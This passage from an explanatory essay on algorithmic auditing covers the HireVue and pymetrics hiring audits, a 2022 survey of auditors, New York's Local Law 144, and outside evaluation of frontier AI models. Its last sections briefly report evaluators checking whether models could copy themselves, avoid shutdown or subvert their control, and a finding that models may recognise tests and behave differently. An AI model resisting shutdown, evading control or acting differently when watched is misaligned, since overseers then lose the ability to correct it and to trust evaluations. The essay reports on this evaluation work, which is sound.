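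The United States already had the kind of threshold for hiring that SMACTR lacked. Federal guidelines use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio for women is 70 ÷ 75, or 0.93. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. ORCAA reported that HireVue's assessments met the legal standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age, but it published no pass rates, so readers could not check this. It also relied on HireVue's own account of which promised fixes were complete.

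### What HireVue announced and what it released

On 12 January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced that the audit had found its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue quoted the audit accurately, but called the audited assessment "a representative use case", although ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business.

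According to the same announcement, HireVue stopped building facial analysis into new assessments early in 2020 and was still removing it from older ones as they came up for annual review. Lindsey Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, said in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) that nonverbal data had usually added only about 0.25% to a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

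Engler (2021), in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, accused HireVue of using a narrow audit to suggest that all its assessments were unbiased. The audit had not tested HireVue's most criticised products, which analysed faces or predicted job performance. In VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied misrepresenting the results. The company told The Markup that its press release had specified the scenario audited, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use.

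Accounts of the report's release also differ, mainly because people meant different things by "public". HireVue offered the eight-page document on its website and described it as publicly available. But Engler had to agree not to share it in any way before he could download it, so he did not quote from it in his article. VentureBeat also reported that readers had to sign a legal agreement. Anyone who accepted the terms could read the report, but the terms hindered public discussion of it. HR Brew's 2022 article *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* describes the full report as available for download and does not mention an agreement.

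The auditors had not examined HireVue's code or training data. Zuloaga told HR Brew that the company had not limited access and had supplied every analysis ORCAA requested. But HireVue had done those analyses itself, so they were not an independent test.

O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment. Her colleague Jacob Appel answered the critics in VentureBeat, saying that the dispute over the release reflected a lack of legal standards. He said that an algorithm audit was whatever the chosen auditor offered, and that the law should require companies to disclose audits as they disclose financial statements.

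### Code and biased data at pymetrics

A second hiring company, pymetrics, gave its auditors much more to examine. Applicants play twelve games, and a model compares their play with that of the employer's best performers. Before releasing a model, the company tests it on a separate set of players, typically more than 10,000, and requires an impact ratio above 0.8. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how four computer scientists from Northeastern University checked this process in the summer of 2020.

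The team read the source code, including material from seven completed client projects, and received the full data for one of them. They then tried to make the software approve a biased model. Employers supply the data on their best performers, so the auditors manipulated that data as a dishonest employer might, for example by submitting players from only one demographic group, or by having one employee play 50 times and inventing records for 50 people. The software either produced a model that passed the fairness test or stopped the process.

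The auditors found one way around the test. A pymetrics data scientist could upload a model without testing it, because the production system did not run the test itself. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The auditors also looked at how pymetrics handled missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, the software filled the gap with the median for all players, and some groups had more gaps than others. Other ways of filling the gaps made little difference to the impact ratios. The auditors could not directly check whether the players in the fairness test resembled real applicants, so they had to rely partly on a study by pymetrics.

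Before starting, the auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and gender. Gender Shades had shown why such combinations matter, and without testing them the pymetrics audit could have missed a disparity affecting only Black women, for example. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 35 Black women pass. The pass rate is 42.5% for Black applicants and 50% for white applicants, and also 42.5% for women and 50% for men. Both impact ratios are 0.85, above the rule's threshold of 0.8, so the model passes. But the ratio for Black women compared with any other group is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.70, which is below the threshold.

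According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in such combinations but saw a legal risk in choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators had not set. The test that pymetrics passed was demanding but covered only a narrow claim. Wilson told HR Brew that he also had not tested whether the games picked out good employees, because he was not a cognitive scientist.

### Payment and independence

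The Northeastern team expected readers to distrust an audit that the company had paid for. Wilson and colleagues describe several safeguards:

- The money went to the university as a grant, and all of it arrived before the auditors delivered their findings.
- The auditors kept their tests secret from pymetrics.
- The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the team could discuss it publicly.
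- The team could publish unfavourable results, though the code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential.

Wilson also published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report online, in *Algorithm Audits*. The four auditors wrote the report alone, but the conference paper that followed in March 2021 had eight authors, four of them from pymetrics, including its chief executive. According to the paper, the company's staff had contributed to the background, design and discussion but had not altered the audit's methods or results.

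In December 2021, 19 people wrote to the executive committee of FAccT, the leading conference on algorithmic fairness, which had published the pymetrics paper. Young and colleagues, three of the 19, describe the letter as objecting, among other things, to audits that the audited company had sponsored and its employees had co-authored. In their own article, they argued that pymetrics had funded the work and set its scope, and that the paper would probably never have appeared if the results had been bad. Wilson had also sat on the conference's executive committee when the paper was accepted. Reviews of medical research have found that company-funded studies tend to favour the funder even when their methods are sound, because funders can influence which questions researchers ask and which results they publish.

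Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited", and a post on its website used the term "third-party auditing". Under a definition based on who has a contract with whom, this was a second-party audit. Wilson's team called it a "cooperative audit" and hoped it would encourage more third-party audits. Young and colleagues acknowledge that Wilson's team had disclosed the funding and restrictions. They also disclose that they themselves knew the founder of Parity, which they describe as a competitor of pymetrics.

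In the original paper, the auditors had defended taking the money. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, many academics and journalists could not afford to do them, and graduate students would be working for nothing. That is a good reason to pay auditors, but not to let the audited company choose and pay them. The team named government and foundation grants as neutral sources of money. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues point to precedents in which auditors were compromised because the audited organisation had selected, paid or employed them.

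Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they examine. Engler argues they have more reason than algorithm auditors to be strict, because missing a fraud can damage their reputation and expose them to lawsuits. A biased algorithm harms scattered individuals who may never find out, so a lenient algorithm auditor risks much less.

O'Neil told AlgorithmWatch that she had tried to persuade large employers to commission audits of the hiring software they used. She argued that they would be liable if the software discriminated, but the employers did not believe this.

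## The 2022 survey of auditors, the first audit law and frontier models

Other auditors had the same trouble as O'Neil in finding willing clients. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed auditors for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), and respondents ranked organisations' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as the two biggest barriers. Several interviewees had encountered the same legal fears that O'Neil described.

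### What auditors told the survey

The three researchers held ten interviews, including one with O'Neil and one with two pymetrics executives, and then sent a questionnaire to contacts at the 189 organisations they had identified. Of the 152 people who replied, 56 had taken part in an audit, and some of the detailed questions received only 43 answers.

Most auditors had built their own methods. Just 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, and 38% used none of the ready-made tools the questionnaire listed. More than 70% measured accuracy for separate subgroups, as Gender Shades had done, but only 24% checked how well an organisation protected whistleblowers. The head of internal audits at a social media company said there were "literally no standards".

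Auditors also had little control over what happened after an audit. About 80% of those surveyed had recommended changes that the organisation did not make. This figure doesn't measure how often organisations reject recommendations, because an auditor with one rejected recommendation counts the same as an auditor with twenty.

| What auditors needed but lacked | Share of 43 auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the organisation to deal with problems within a set time | 65% |
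| The power to require specific changes before launch | 53% |
| Reports of harm after launch | 42% |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| The ability to publish a report | 37% |

No first-party auditor reported lacking data or technical access, compared with 58% of second-party and 50% of third-party auditors. The samples were very small, as 12 respondents had done first-party audits, 16 second-party and 11 third-party.

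Auditors wanted audit results disclosed but rarely published their own. Among all respondents, 82% thought the law should require organisations to disclose audit results, although they split almost evenly between full disclosure and key figures only. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only seven supplied any documentation and only four supplied results. Several blamed client confidentiality. O'Neil said she could not demand disclosure because clients would not hire her if she did. A legal duty would solve that problem, because clients could no longer avoid publication by choosing a more discreet auditor.

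*Who Audits the Auditors?* also argues that publishing earns trust, because the auditors whom respondents named as the best in the field had all published audits. This is weak evidence, since few people can judge an audit they haven't seen. Those named included Buolamwini and Raji, two of the survey's three authors.

The authors made six recommendations:

1. The law should require organisations that own or operate AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards.
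2. Organisations should tell people when an algorithm is involved in a decision about them.
3. They should disclose the main findings of audits so that others can review them.
4. Auditors should consider harm in the real world, and there should be a standard way to report it.
5. The people most at risk of harm should take part in audits.
6. Someone should evaluate the auditors and perhaps accredit them.

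The first recommendation, to make audits mandatory, had the most support. It was favored by 95% of respondents, though 53% would limit the requirement to high-stakes systems. Accreditation ranked near the bottom of 13 possible reforms, and 75 respondents put it last. The paper raised it anyway because auditors worried about careless work by their peers, but warned that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups without formal credentials.

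The survey is a better guide to the views of professional auditors in rich countries than to auditing in general. Ninety replies came from the United States and 34 from Britain and the EU, while Africa, Asia and South America supplied one auditor each. The researchers did not systematically seek out community-led audits. They and their respondents also had a stake in the answers, because laws requiring audits create work for auditors.

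### Legal risks to outsiders

Third-party auditors can publish without a client's permission, but they can face legal threats. A journalist who scraped data for audits said in the survey that the biggest barrier was probably the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking law that had worried Sandvig and colleagues in 2014. Sandvig and Christo Wilson, who later audited pymetrics, had since challenged the Act in court. In 2020 a federal court ruled in their case, Sandvig v. Barr, that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate it. The journalist welcomed the ruling but said that courts disagreed and that the legal threat remained. The Supreme Court read the Act more narrowly in 2021, in a case about a police officer who had misused a database, but a company can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

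*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and colleagues, argued that protection from lawsuits would not be enough. In older fields, it found auditors who struggled to get access, worked to vague standards or had their findings kept secret by non-disclosure agreements. The investor Kai-Fu Lee had suggested that internal audits might be "better than regulations", and offered companies' environmental and social reporting as a model. Raji and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from such reporting, where conflicts of interest can compromise even outside auditors. They concluded that governments would have to design a system in which third parties could work effectively, because requiring audits would not create one.

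### New York's Local Law 144

New York City was the first to require algorithmic audits, but only for hiring and promotion. The council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use automated tools to choose candidates must have them independently audited for bias every year, post the results and notify candidates about the tools, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers that don't comply can face civil penalties. The European Union has since required independent audits of very large online platforms.

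The audit centres on the impact ratio, the measure that pymetrics used to test its models. If a tool selects 60 of 300 women (20%) and 100 of 400 men (25%), the ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.25, or 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths rule. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although anyone who sued under anti-discrimination law could use that ratio as evidence. The city's rules require ratios for combinations of sex and race, which the pymetrics audit had left out, but not for age or disability. O'Neil had told the survey team that she feared laws would define an audit too narrowly. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to assess whether a tool picks good employees, or whether anyone should use it.

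The rules bar auditors who helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes these as third-party audits, but they are second-party audits if the test is whether the auditor works under contract to the employer.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An employer that posts nothing may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a problem the researchers called "null compliance". Nearly all the audits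 the students found reported ratios above 0.8, which could mean that the tools were fair or that employers with worse results did not publish them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can investigate, but it found very little. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential ones. The 17 were not proven violations, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The department had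 particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, and complaints were unlikely to reveal these cases because candidates who don't know about a tool have no reason to complain about it. According to DCI Consulting, the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Outside evaluators of frontier models

By the time New York began enforcing its law, outside groups had started to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported independent evaluation before release beginning with GPT-4, which it launched in March 2023. ARC Evals, part of a Californian non-profit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found that they could not do so effectively.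 But it could not train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and it did not test the version that OpenAI released.

ARC Evals later became METR, an independent non-profit. METR said it had done its early work with AI companies under non-disclosure agreements and without the access needed for a proper evaluation. It also tried to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw the companies and would warn the public of any danger. Access later improved. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text the models produced while reasoning.

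Evaluators wanted to go further and work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers, pointed to a recent breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem behind it had arisen long before outsiders usually run their tests. In 2020, Raji and Gebru had similarly argued for auditing products before launch, but by the company's own staff.

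In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff were receiving this access, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. OpenAI started with a smaller step. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff will look for models' attempts to subvert their own training or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

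NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise.

### The survey's barriers inside AI companies

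Access is the barrier that has eased most, at least for the few groups that the companies admit. Publication is still in dispute. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators published, for fear of exposing trade secrets. One person who had dealt with the companies said that an evaluator could need information the companies wanted to protect in order to judge a model's risk.

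METR ran into this problem almost immediately. In November, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed what was missing as far as it could. Readers of ORCAA's HireVue report had no comparable account of what they could not see, but METR's readers still have to take its reasoning largely on trust.

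A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. On 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that can read it in private.

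Evaluators' independence has improved less than their access. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But companies still choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that has signed an agreement with the company it evaluates is not a third party under the contract test, even if neither pays the other. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic concedes in the same announcement that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) had already warned that established audit firms and investors were shaping the field.

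Reuters also reports that the companies discussed barring evaluators placed at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make it harder for one team to compare rivals, and such a comparison had given Gender Shades much of its force.

Evaluators still depend on the company they evaluate to act on their findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, almost four months later. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, so METR can make a disagreement public, but Anthropic decides what to do about it.

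### What evaluators took from algorithmic auditing

Some of the influence of algorithmic auditing on the auditing of frontier models is documented. In its case for working inside companies, Apollo links to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, including Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn. The paper appeared at FAccT, the conference that had published the pymetrics audit.

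Other similarities probably come from a shared source. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that many of its principles build on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. SMACTR also drew on older industries, so a similarity between the two does not show that Apollo copied SMACTR. OpenAI's rules include a "responsible disclosure" period before publication, much like the warning that Gender Shades gave companies, but computer security researchers had used the practice before either.

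The two groups also look for different harms. Most of the audits described so far tested whether a product treated some people worse than others, and those people were already defendants, job applicants or subjects of police face searches. Frontier evaluators often look for events that have not happened, such as a model escaping its developer's control, so they can't count past victims. Unlike a face classifier, a frontier model may also recognise a test and behave differently, as Apollo Research found in earlier work with OpenAI.

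Frontier evaluators also lack an agreed measure, and more access would not settle disagreements over how to interpret the evidence. ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which error rate mattered, but anyone could calculate both from the same public data. An employer in New York can at least compare its impact ratio with 0.8. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence about Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to read it.

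More companies will soon need evaluators. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.
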